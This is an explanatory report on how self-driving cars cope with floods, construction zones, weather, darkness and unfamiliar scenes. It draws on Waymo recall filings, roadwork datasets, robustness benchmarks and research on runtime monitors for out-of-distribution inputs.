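Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, which makes sense because a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it.

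The car detected the water, so detection was not the only problem. Better detection may still have helped, because the car had identified the water only as potentially impassable. Cameras, LiDAR and radar can't directly measure the depth of muddy water. Smooth water can also reflect laser pulses away like a mirror, leaving a hole in the point cloud where the road should be.

A detailed map could help. If the road in the middle of a dip is 60 centimetres lower than at the water's edge, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep, provided that the flood hasn't washed the road away. The car would still have to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Suppose that stopping for harmless water costs 1 unit, in delay and the risk of a rear-end collision, and that entering deep water costs 200. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds

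1 / (1 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

With these invented numbers, a car should stop long before it is sure. Slowing down first is reasonable because it gives the sensors more time, but the car eventually has to stop if the doubt remains. Stopping is more dangerous with fast traffic behind, which might explain why the defect concerned higher-speed roads. That is a guess, because the description of the cause is blank in the filing.

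Waymo's same-day restrictions used weather-related controls and map changes meant to keep its cars away from floods on fast roads. Every affected car received them without a workshop visit. The permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter that required Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended filing.

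Despite the restrictions, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the update, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* lists pauses in May in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. A restriction based on weather and maps only works if it covers the right street at the right time, but a blocked drain can flood a street that no map marks as risky.

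In November, cars in San Francisco caused a different problem by stopping in floodwater. On the 18th, one blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, a city park, and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., after the cars had got stuck. Engadget also describes a car that stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. These cars had not avoided the flooded streets, whether their software stopped them or the water disabled them. Stopping early enough to turn round would have been better for riders and traffic.

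Waymo acted earlier in the next two storms. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that it paused its Bay Area service before the storm of 23 November, when officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel. It also parked its cars in Los Angeles on 1 December. These pauses are weak evidence that the cars handle rain worse than people do, because some services with human drivers also stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash had suspended operations in parts of the city, while Uber was offering free rides to shelters. The cars stranded on 18 November are stronger evidence of a problem, since Waymo had judged the conditions suitable for driving that morning.

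## Why are construction zones hard for a self-driving car?

Roadworks can confuse a self-driving car even on a clear day with every sensor working, because the road itself has changed. The car encounters objects that are rare elsewhere, such as barrels, diggers, workers and arrow boards (panels whose lit arrows direct traffic to one side), and their layout differs at every site. Temporary signs override the painted markings, and the car's stored map of the lanes may show the road as it was before the work began.

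### Two lane lines with cones between them

Suppose a crew closes a freeway lane by placing a diagonal row of cones from one of its white lines to the other. For a lane-keeping module that receives only the positions of the lines, this is a concept shift. Training on more pictures of lane lines wouldn't help, because the module's input is the same whether the lane is open or closed. For a model that also detects the cones, the closure is a covariate shift, which more training examples can reduce.

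Detecting the cones isn't always enough to determine where the car can drive. A straight row of cones midway between the lines may mean that the crew has closed the lane, or that it has divided a wider stretch of road into temporary lanes that don't follow the painted lines. Human drivers know which from a sign half a kilometre back. A model that uses only the current image faces a concept shift again, because the same image can show either layout.

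| Difficulty | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | Diggers, barrels and workers look unusual and are more common than elsewhere | Covariate and label shift |
| New layouts | Objects stand in arrangements missing from the training data | Covariate shift, if the model sees the whole scene |
| Temporary signs | The same paint has a different meaning | Concept shift, if the model misses or forgets the sign |
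| Outdated maps | A stored lane is closed or has moved | Concept shift, for any module that relies on the map |

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) requires the activity in a work zone to "redefine the road network and hence traffic rules on that road", so a cone in a parking lot doesn't count.

### Recognising a work zone

Work zones are scarce in driving data. The nuScenes dataset has only 19 drives through them, and Waymo's Perception Dataset has labels for cones but no tag for construction scenes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore built their own collection of 7,416 images from 18 American cities. They took 2,338 with a phone while driving around Pittsburgh, and the other 5,078 come from videos recorded by a road-inspection business. Software picked out frames that might show roadworks, using a low confidence threshold to avoid missing many, and people then chose the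 useful ones.

The annotators outlined 15 types of object, including cones, barriers, workers and police cars. They also transcribed the signs and wrote a description of each scene. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, so researchers can't use the dataset to measure how much harder roadworks are for a self-driving car at night, when crews often close freeway lanes.

The team first tested open-vocabulary models, which search for any object named in a text prompt without special training on it. They then trained Mask R-CNN, a conventional detector, on ROADWork. They also tested the vision-language model LLaVA on scene descriptions before and after training. The table shows the better of the two open-vocabulary models.

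| Task | Score | General model | Trained on ROADWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting work-zone objects | AP | 4.2 | 29.9 |
| Telling temporary signs apart | AP | 1.1 | 17.6 |
| Describing the scene | SPICE | 9.9 | 42.7 |

These AP scores look low because they average over several IoU thresholds, some of them very strict. At a threshold of 0.5, the object detection scores were 6.3 and 48.3. SPICE measures how well the objects and relations in a description match those in one written by a human. All these scores are from 2024 and are outdated as a measure of general vision models.

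The general models failed partly by misnaming objects. Ghosh and colleagues used one of them, Detic, to speed up their labelling, but they kept only its outlines because so many of its names were wrong. A car could still avoid a barrel that its software mislabelled as a vase, but it couldn't infer from a row of barrels mislabelled this way that the lane was closed.

The improvement in the descriptions may also be smaller than it looks. One person wrote all the human descriptions in a terse, consistent style, and LLaVA learned that style in training along with the content. The trained model still described things that weren't there. Giving it the detector's list of objects made this less frequent and raised its score to 46.6.

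Training also made work zones easier to find. Ghosh and colleagues counted an image as a work zone if it showed at least three work-zone objects of at least two types, covering a tenth of the picture. With this rule, Detic found 32 work-zone images in BDD100K at 52% precision, while the trained detector found 411 at 85% precision. Those 411 images make up about 0.4% of the dataset, although the rule would miss a site that was still far ahead.

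Equipment also varies between cities. When the team added training data one city at a time, the AP on all cities rose by 7.4 points. They also trained a detector with labels from one city and only unlabelled images from the others. Its AP at the 0.5 threshold was lower than that of a detector trained on labels from every city, by 5.4 points for cones and 20.7 points for vertical panels, the upright striped boards that mark the edge of a closure. As in the comparison of San Francisco and the suburbs, the detectors differed in both the location and the amount of their labelled data.

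### Reading signs and choosing a path

The temporary signs in the ROADWork dataset carry 360 different texts and 62 kinds of picture. Some apply only to pedestrians or delivery drivers, and some make sense only together with another sign. Ghosh and colleagues tested Glass, a model that finds and reads text in photographs. It read 56% of the words correctly overall, but only 13% of those on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

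In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, for example, a sign 1.2 metres wide appears 32 pixels wide at 75 metres. At 65 mph, the car covers that distance in 2.6 seconds. If it can't read the sign until it is that close, it has little time to change lanes.

To fix this, the team used the trained detector to find each sign, then cut the sign out and enlarged it before reading the text. Doubling the size raised word accuracy on small signs to 34.5%, but it also led to more invented text. Across all signs, the share of read characters that were correct fell from 98% to 86%.

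A self-driving car also has to keep obeying an instruction when it can no longer see the person giving it. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign and turns it to "SLOW" after a truck has passed. Until then, the instruction to wait applies even if something hides the worker. In a similar situation in May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

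Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict a drivable path through roadworks. The model received an image and the first five of 20 evenly spaced points along the recorded car's route, then predicted the other 15. They measured its error as the angle, seen from the camera, between the predicted and true points. They compared two versions trained on ROADWork paths, one that had learned to recognise objects from ordinary city streets and one that had learned from ROADWork.

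Recognising work-zone objects raised the share of paths within half a degree of the true path from 67.2% to 75.3%, and the share of end points within half a degree from 43.7% to 53.6%. At 30 metres, half a degree is only 26 centimetres sideways. But for a camera 1.5 metres above the road, it can mean an error of about 6 metres along the road, which is enough to mistake one gap in the cones for the next.

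The model failed in heavily blocked work zones, where it is needed most. In one sequence it predicted a path into the roadwork objects and corrected it only when the camera was closer. The score may sometimes understate the model's performance, since the recordings contain just one route and another might have been equally safe. The model is also given the first quarter of the route, which may already show which way the driver began to turn.

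### Detecting roadworks in Berlin

American data can help train a roadwork detector for Germany, but the two countries mark roadwork with different objects. In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) removed the parts of the American ROADWork dataset that don't fit German roads. Cones made up 68% of the remaining objects, partly because a cone detector had helped select the images. In the team's own 2,000 Berlin images, cones made up less than 1%, a large label shift that arises because German crews mostly use barriers and vertical panels. The team trained a fast camera-based detector on the American images first and then on the Berlin ones.

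An early version of the model often detected roadworks where there were none. The team ran it on about 20 hours of driving, collected more than 3,200 frames it got wrong, and added them to the data as examples without roadworks. A model trained with many more such background images made over 80% fewer false detections and missed 25% fewer objects.

The system matches each object the camera detects with a shape measured by LiDAR and waits until it has seen the object several times. It then groups nearby objects into one site. For example, it groups two vertical panels if they are within 12 metres of each other along the road and 1.5 metres sideways. The system requires five sightings at 50 km/h but only two at 100 km/h, because it gets fewer frames before the car arrives. It therefore accepts less evidence at high speed, where braking for a false alarm is more dangerous.

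Wullrich and colleagues set a high confidence threshold to avoid such braking. At that threshold, about 99% of the barrier and panel detections were correct, but the detector found only 76% of the barriers and 75% of the panels that direct traffic to the left. The team attributes most of the misses to distant objects that the car would detect as it got closer.

In a test on recordings from eleven Berlin construction sites, none of them used in training, the system found all eleven. Its measurements of their corners were off by 0.32 metres on average. That is accurate enough to help a car steer past a site, though the system didn't do any steering itself. Eleven sites in one city, recorded by one research car, are too few to estimate how often it would miss a site.

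The car's low-resolution LiDAR also detects cones only at very close range. On bends, the system can join panels from opposite sides of the road into one site. It ignores objects more than 50 metres away, a distance that a car covers in 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. With the illustrative friction for dry asphalt used earlier, the car would need about 56 metres to stop from that speed, even with no reaction time. The system is therefore better suited to city streets than to freeways.

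### When the stored map is wrong

Knowing about a closure in advance would give the car more time. Berlin's public map of roadworks listed nine of the eleven sites, but none of the entries matched what Wullrich and colleagues measured. Some were half a block from the real site, and others didn't show that a whole lane was closed. The team recorded one site in November 2024 that the city didn't list until late April 2025.

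A car can also check its map against what its sensors detect. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) built the first dataset for this task. To find places where the road had changed, they searched thousands of hours of driving recorded by a fleet of autonomous vehicles over nine months. In one example, a crew had stripped the old lane paint and left faint dark strips on the road.

Even so, Lambert and Hays found few real changes to learn from, so they trained their models largely on simulated ones, which are easier to produce because they require altering only the map, not the street. For example, if someone deletes a crossing from a correct map and pairs the map with the original camera images, the two are known to disagree. Lambert and Hays compared maps with images both from the car's viewpoint and from above, and found that models trained this way could also recognise real changes.

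The rarity of road changes also makes a model's warnings less reliable in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stretch of road in a thousand has changed, and that a model detects 90% of the changes but raises a false alarm on 5% of the unchanged stretches. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A fleet could wait for several cars to report the same change before updating the map, but the first car to arrive would still have to rely on its own detection.

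This approach can also fail when a crew closes a lane with cones but leaves the paint unchanged. The painted lines still match the map, so a model that compared only lines would not detect the closure.

### Waymo's freeway recall

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways without a human driver.

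Six of the entries were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

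The 13 entries happened on only three days. All the cars ran the same driving system, so if one car mishandled a closure, the next was likely to mishandle it too. The count of 13 is therefore a poor measure of how many different situations the cars couldn't handle.

In the filing, Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing doesn't give the number of entries due to each cause. Wrongly prioritising other hazards is a planning error, which better perception might not fix.

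Suppose a planner calculates a 90% probability that the next lane is closed and assigns a penalty of 10 to entering a closed lane. Moving over then has an expected penalty of 9. The planner estimates that staying in its lane carries a 20% chance of an accident, which has a penalty of 100, so staying has an expected penalty of 20 and the car moves over. Perfect recognition of the roadworks would raise the expected penalty for moving only to 10, and the car would still enter the closed lane. With these invented numbers, engineers would have to more than double the penalty for entering a closed lane, or make sure that the planner also evaluates braking.

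Waymo's remedy addresses both causes. The software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing down helps even if the car has already entered a zone by mistake. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, said the car sped up.

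Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more when a car enters a zone. Remote help is limited at freeway speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins said the communication delay was a major issue at 70 mph. If a remote worker took ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car would have travelled more than 300 metres.

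Waymo resumed freeway operations on 25 June, and all the driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) treats the return of passengers to freeways a month later as the end of the recall. Rider service restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with four other markets to follow, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

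Tiền Phong reported that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so on 9 November, even though Waymo had changed the cars' operating limits on 6 November to prevent it. The incidents included three cars that drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

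The 11 entries in autumn, after 13 in spring, show that the June remedy left a serious problem unsolved. California's regulator reached a similar conclusion when it imposed the freeway ban on 11 November, noting that the new incidents had followed corrective action for the May ones. The counts don't show whether the software had improved, because Waymo's fleet had grown and the risk per mile can't be calculated without knowing the number of freeway miles in each period.

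On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The permanent remedy was still unfinished the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Hawkins told KJZZ that a software update for these problems had already gone out to the fleet, but he may have meant the temporary remedy, which all the cars had by 11 November. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the temporary fix simply removed the cars' ability to use freeways.

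Waymo's cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). They continue to carry passengers on surface streets, and Waymo tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get California's ban lifted, Waymo has to show the regulator that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

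### The construction pit in Chongqing

In August 2025, a robotaxi operated by the Chinese company Baidu ended up in a construction pit in Chongqing. Unlike the Waymo cases, this one has no publicly established cause. It isn't clear whether barriers were in place when the car arrived, whether its sensors detected them or the pit, or whether its map still showed an open road. The car may also have detected the danger but planned badly, so the accident can't be counted as a perception failure.

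A pit is harder to detect than an object of the same size because it doesn't rise above the road. Suppose a LiDAR is mounted 2 metres high and a pit is 2 metres wide. From 20 metres away, a pulse that just clears the near edge hits the far wall only 20 centimetres below the road surface. The car has to come within 4 metres before the sensor can detect anything a metre down. From farther away, the sensor may register only a narrow gap in the laser points, much like the gap left by a puddle. A driverless car therefore depends heavily on the crew to put barriers around the pit.

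## Which shifts cost the most, and do they add up?

In published tests, a camera detector lost 60% of its score at night, a LiDAR detector lost 39% in rain, and moving between San Francisco and the suburbs lowered the score by about 15%. These figures can't be used to rank the shifts because the tests used different detectors, metrics and scenes. The 15% figure comes from comparing two detectors on the same scenes, while the other two come from comparing one detector on two sets of scenes.

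Even within the Kirkland tests, how much rain reduced detection performance depended on the detector and on how the boxes were scored. Ranking the shifts fairly requires using the same model and scoring method throughout and changing one condition at a time. The dry Kirkland frames made it possible to separate the effect of location from that of rain, but few datasets contain such a subset.

### Changing one factor at a time

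In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained policies that steer from camera images, then tested them in conditions that differed from the training data in zero to three of five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day, and the other road users (cars or animals).

In these closed-loop tests, the VISTA simulator shifted images from a recorded real drive after each action to match the car's new position. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, and a policy succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how far success fell on average when one factor changed.

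| Single change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

The near-tie at the top comes from averaging policies that differed a lot. The most successful policy, trained on rural roads in dry summer daylight, lost 39% in the city but only 8% at night.

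### Policies built on pretrained vision models

Most of the policies used a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Some ViTs learned directly from the driving images. Others used descriptions of each patch from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large vision models already trained on huge image collections. Mallak and Maalouf left those models unchanged and trained only the part that steers.

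| Policy | Success with one change | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| ViT with 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT on DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| ViT on CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| ViT on BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

With three changes, every policy built on a pretrained model stayed above 85%, and all the others fell below 50%. This is probably because the pretraining data already included cities, snow and darkness, so only the part that steers had not been trained on these conditions.

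The 16-frame ViT's success rate barely fell at the first change, but it was only 61% in the training condition, compared with 100% for the single-frame ViT. A small drop can therefore mean that a policy already performed poorly before the shift.

Pretrained features also take time to compute. The plain ViT needed 17 milliseconds per image, DINO about 40 and CLIP about 67. BLIP-2 needed 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 metres. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 were all too slow to process 30 images per second on the hardware in the study.

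The BLIP-2 policy did slightly better with three changes than with one, but the two averages cover different conditions, so this doesn't mean that extra changes made driving easier. The one-change average covers five conditions, including a dry summer day in the city, where the policy succeeded only 60.6% of the time. The three-change average covers only three conditions, all with animals: snowy winter, the city at night, and the city in rain. The claim that these policies tolerate three changes is therefore based on very few combinations.

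### Do the losses add up?

If the losses added up, a developer could measure each change separately and calculate the loss for any combination. From one training condition, the five factors allow eight single changes but 95 combinations, although some, such as snow in summer, hardly ever occur.

Even unrelated losses don't add up exactly. If the city and the night each independently remove 31% of successes, 48% of them remain (0.69 × 0.69), so the combined loss is 52% instead of 62%.

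Mallak and Maalouf measured an average loss of only 28.6% when they changed the setting to a city at night, less than for the city or night alone. They suggest that street lighting may bring back edges that help the policy steer. Changing to a rainy city with animals produced a loss of 22.3%, although the losses from the three changes made separately sum to 48.3%.

In the city, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded 60.6% of the time on dry days, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in daytime rain. Street lamps can't explain why it also did better in the rain. The dry daytime recordings may have been harder because they had different bends and traffic, in which case the test changed more than the time of day or the weather.

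Other combinations reduced performance far more. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81.0%, and adding animals raised the loss to 82.6%. Changing from autumn to summer and from day to night reduced it by 68.8%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that season and darkness worsen each other's effects.

That may be true, but a change from spring to summer can only be tested on a policy trained in spring, while the 31% average for night also includes policies trained in summer. The spring policy may just have been bad at night. To show an interaction, researchers would need to test the same policy at night alone, in the new season alone and under both together. The study gives good reason to test combinations directly, but weaker evidence about which ones are worst.

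### More recordings or more varied ones

A ViT trained on 14 summer recordings succeeded in 57.2% of unfamiliar conditions on average, compared with 52.4% for one trained on 5 summer recordings. The extra recordings therefore probably account for only about 4.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf attribute an 11.8-point gain to more data, but their 45.4% baseline came from a ViT trained on 5 spring recordings, so the larger gain may also reflect the change of season.

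A policy trained on a single autumn recording also scored higher (51.5%) than the one trained on five spring recordings. This supports the paper's view that the content of the recordings can matter as much as their number. The comparison is rough, though, because each policy's average covers the conditions unfamiliar to it, which depend on what it trained on.

The same problem affects the paper's advice to train on snowy winter recordings when only one factor is likely to change. After one change, the winter policy succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 65% for a summer policy trained on the same number of recordings. But of the test conditions the paper lists, only the one that replaces cars with animals differs from the winter training data in a single factor. The summer policy's single changes included moving to the city and driving at night. After two changes, both policies succeeded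 about half the time.

The evidence for variety is better because it comes from policies tested in many of the same conditions. Adding rural night recordings to the BLIP-2 policy's training data raised its success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, while success in the original condition fell only from 100% to 98.3%. Adding daytime city recordings as well raised success in the rainy city to 93.1%, from 80.7% for the original policy. Success on snowy winter roads fell slightly, from 99.1% to 94.1%.

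All these results come from a preprint on simple policies that had cameras but no LiDAR or radar. Each run lasted only 6.7 seconds. If failures were independent, a policy that succeeded in 90% of such runs would complete nine in a row, or about one minute of driving, only 39% of the time. The percentages can help compare changes, but they are weak evidence of how safely a complete driving system would handle them.

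### Why rain costs a camera policy so little

The 7% loss in rain is compatible with the 39% loss for LiDAR detection in Kirkland because the two systems had different tasks. The camera policy only had to keep the car on course for a few seconds, and moderate rain leaves the road's edges and markings visible. The LiDAR detector had to draw an accurate box around each vehicle, including distant ones with few laser points left.

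Rain does more harm when a camera has to find objects. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera detector on the dry scenes in nuScenes. Its mAP was 29.7 on other dry scenes and 21.5 in real rain, a loss of 28%. The same kind of detector, trained on daytime scenes, fell from 30.5 by day to 1.6 at night, a loss of 95%. Some of that loss comes from the night scenes themselves, but the gap is large enough to suggest that night is much worse than rain for this detector.

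### Grading the weather in a synthetic city

A fully synthetic dataset avoids the problem of comparing different recorded drives. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains 4,250 simulated driving sequences with fixed conditions and 600 in which the conditions change gradually. The simulator sampled the height of the sun, the amount of cloud, rain and fog, and the density of traffic independently, so heavy traffic was no more likely at night than during the day.

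Sun and colleagues trained models only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. The table shows scores for object detection and for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Losses are relative to a clear day. The scores are from 2022 and don't show what current models can do.

| Condition | Detection (mAP) | Loss | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
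| Clear day | 46.9 | – | 83.6 | – |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 12% | 79.4 | 5% |
| Rain | 41.3 | 12% | 54.6 | 35% |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 20% | 60.8 | 27% |
| Fog | 21.0 | 55% | 62.4 | 25% |
| Night | 15.4 | 67% | 42.8 | 49% |

Night was the worst condition for detection, segmentation, and estimating distance and motion from images. Fog hurt detection much more than rain did, but rain hurt segmentation more. One reason is that the segmentation model labelled a quarter of the sky as buildings in rain, compared with 2% in fog. The detector doesn't label the sky, so it can't make that mistake.

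The losses also depend on how severe the simulated weather is. The simulator sets fog density on a scale from 0 to 100, which doesn't translate directly into metres of visibility. The finding that fog degrades detection more than rain therefore applies to these settings, and lighter fog might reverse it.

On real images from BDD100K, the same kind of segmentation model lost 57% at night and 22% in rain, compared with 49% and 35% in the simulator. The loss was larger at night in both cases, but the simulator underestimated it and overestimated the loss in rain. The dataset includes combinations such as rain at night, but these tests change only the weather or only the hour, so they can't show whether the losses add up.

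### Splitting the same recordings differently

Researchers can also create a shift from real data by choosing which scenes to leave out of training. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this with about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's Motion Dataset. The models predicted where a vehicle would go next.

In each experiment, Navarro and colleagues ranked or grouped the scenes by one property and kept an extreme 15% for testing. One test set contained the scenes with the most bystanders, meaning road users who don't affect the car's behaviour. The researchers deleted the bystanders from these scenes, which ideally shouldn't change a model's predictions. A second set contained the scenes most relevant to safety, and a third contained the most distinctive road layouts. A random split served as a control.

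They tested four full models and a naive one that received only the vehicle's own past path, without the map or other road users. The table shows how much the errors changed from familiar scenes to the test scenes, with the four full models averaged. The error is the distance between the vehicle's true final position and the closest of six predicted positions. A collision means that a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's true path.

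| Test scenes | Final error, naive model | Final error, full models | Collision rate, full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1% | +0.4% | +1% |
| Many bystanders, then deleted | +12% | +23% | −24% |
| Relevant to safety | +3% | +13% | +30% |
| Unusual road layouts | −5% | +17% | −5% |

The random split hardly changed the errors, so the larger changes come from the choice of scenes. Which shift is worst depends on the measure. Deleting bystanders raised the final error most but lowered the collision rate. The safety-relevant scenes raised the final error least and the collision rate most. The collision rate is probably closer to what matters to a car company.

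The naive model helps check whether only the chosen factor changed. It receives no data on other road users, so deleting them can't affect it, yet its error rose by 12% in those scenes. The scenes must have been harder in other ways, perhaps because vehicles moved differently. If this difficulty raised the full models' errors by the same proportion, the shift accounts for a rise of only about 10% (1.23 / 1.12). The same calculation gives about 10% for the safety-relevant scenes and 23% for the road layouts, so road layout becomes the shift with the largest effect. This correction is rough because the naive model's errors were already several times larger.

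Navarro and colleagues couldn't include night or weather because datasets of paths generally don't record them. Their three special test sets share few scenes, and each experiment measures only one shift. Researchers could use the method to test combinations of shifts by holding out scenes that are extreme in two ways, although a dataset might contain few of them.

### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

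Altering existing images keeps the street, traffic and labels the same, so it isolates a change better than the other designs. Xie and colleagues built the RoboBEV benchmark by altering the nuScenes validation images in eight ways, including darkness, fog, snow and motion blur, at three strengths each. They tested 30 models that use only cameras and 3 that combine cameras with LiDAR. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark for LiDAR, with disturbances such as fog, rain, snow and missing laser beams.

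The RoboBEV results are in the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. DETR3D, a camera detector, kept 93% of its score in simulated fog, 66% in darkness and 45% in snow. The smaller version of another detector, BEVerse, kept 60%, 13% and 14%. DETR3D lost only 7% in fog, while the detector in SHIFT lost 55%. The two simulations produce very different images of fog, and their results also come from different detectors and scores.

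Detectors that scored higher on the original images didn't always score higher on the altered ones. Sparse4D scored 0.54 on the original images and DETR3D scored 0.42, but both averaged about 0.30 on the altered ones. The sensors made a larger difference. In simulated darkness, the camera-only version of BEVFusion lost 74% of its score, but the version that also had LiDAR lost only 5%. This small loss is further evidence that darkness wasn't the main reason LiDAR detectors did so badly in the real night scenes of nuScenes.

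Xie and colleagues checked the realism of their altered images by training a detector on them and testing it in real conditions. The training raised the detector's score in real night scenes from 0.085 to 0.125. An ordinary detector scored 0.387 by day, so the training recovered only 13% of the loss. In real rain the score rose from 0.320 to 0.330, recovering 15%. When the team both trained and tested DETR3D on altered images, it recovered 58% of the loss in darkness and 83% in snow.

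The alterations therefore reproduce some of the effects of real shifts, but a detector that works well in simulated darkness may still fail on a real street at night. A darkened daytime image still has daytime traffic and shadows, and it lacks the glare of oncoming headlights.

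## Can a car tell that conditions differ from its training data?

A car can measure rain, darkness and its own position, so it can detect some shifts directly. Recognising unfamiliar scenes in general is much harder, because nobody can list them all in advance. A detector published in April 2026 clearly outperforms other detectors at spotting unfamiliar traffic, but it is far too unreliable to be the only basis for stopping a car.

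### Unusual, wrong or out of bounds

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it operates. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. ODD monitors check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for inputs the model is likely to get wrong. The team tested the idea on detecting runways from landing aircraft, but the distinction also applies to cars, as these illustrative scenes show.

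| Scene | Unusual input? | Model likely to be wrong? | Outside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carnival float parked on an empty, sunny street | Yes | No | No |
| A lane that looks open, although a sign half a kilometre back closed it | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary street one block beyond the service area | No | No | Yes |
| Dense fog, for a car limited to fair weather | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The float looks strange, but a detector can still draw a good box around it, and the car can steer past. The closed lane resembles thousands of training images in which driving on was correct, so an OOD monitor would raise no alarm. (The example assumes that the car's ODD includes roadworks and that its model uses only the current image.)

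*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions. It warns that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety. Familiar inputs aren't always safe either, because a model often misclassifies some of its own training examples (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024).

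Leaving the ODD matters even if the car still drives well. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical car that can still drive but can no longer stop itself safely. If a fault then occurs, whether the car stops safely may depend on luck.

### Scoring a monitor

A monitor scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more shifted inputs but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of shifted inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs that cause false alarms, at every threshold.

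The usual summary is the area under this curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three shifted scenes score 9, 6 and 3, and three ordinary ones score 5, 2 and 1. The shifted scene scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor gets 100%.

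### Confidence and disagreement between models

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence, an approach that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested as a baseline. Many classifiers compute a raw score z for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j)

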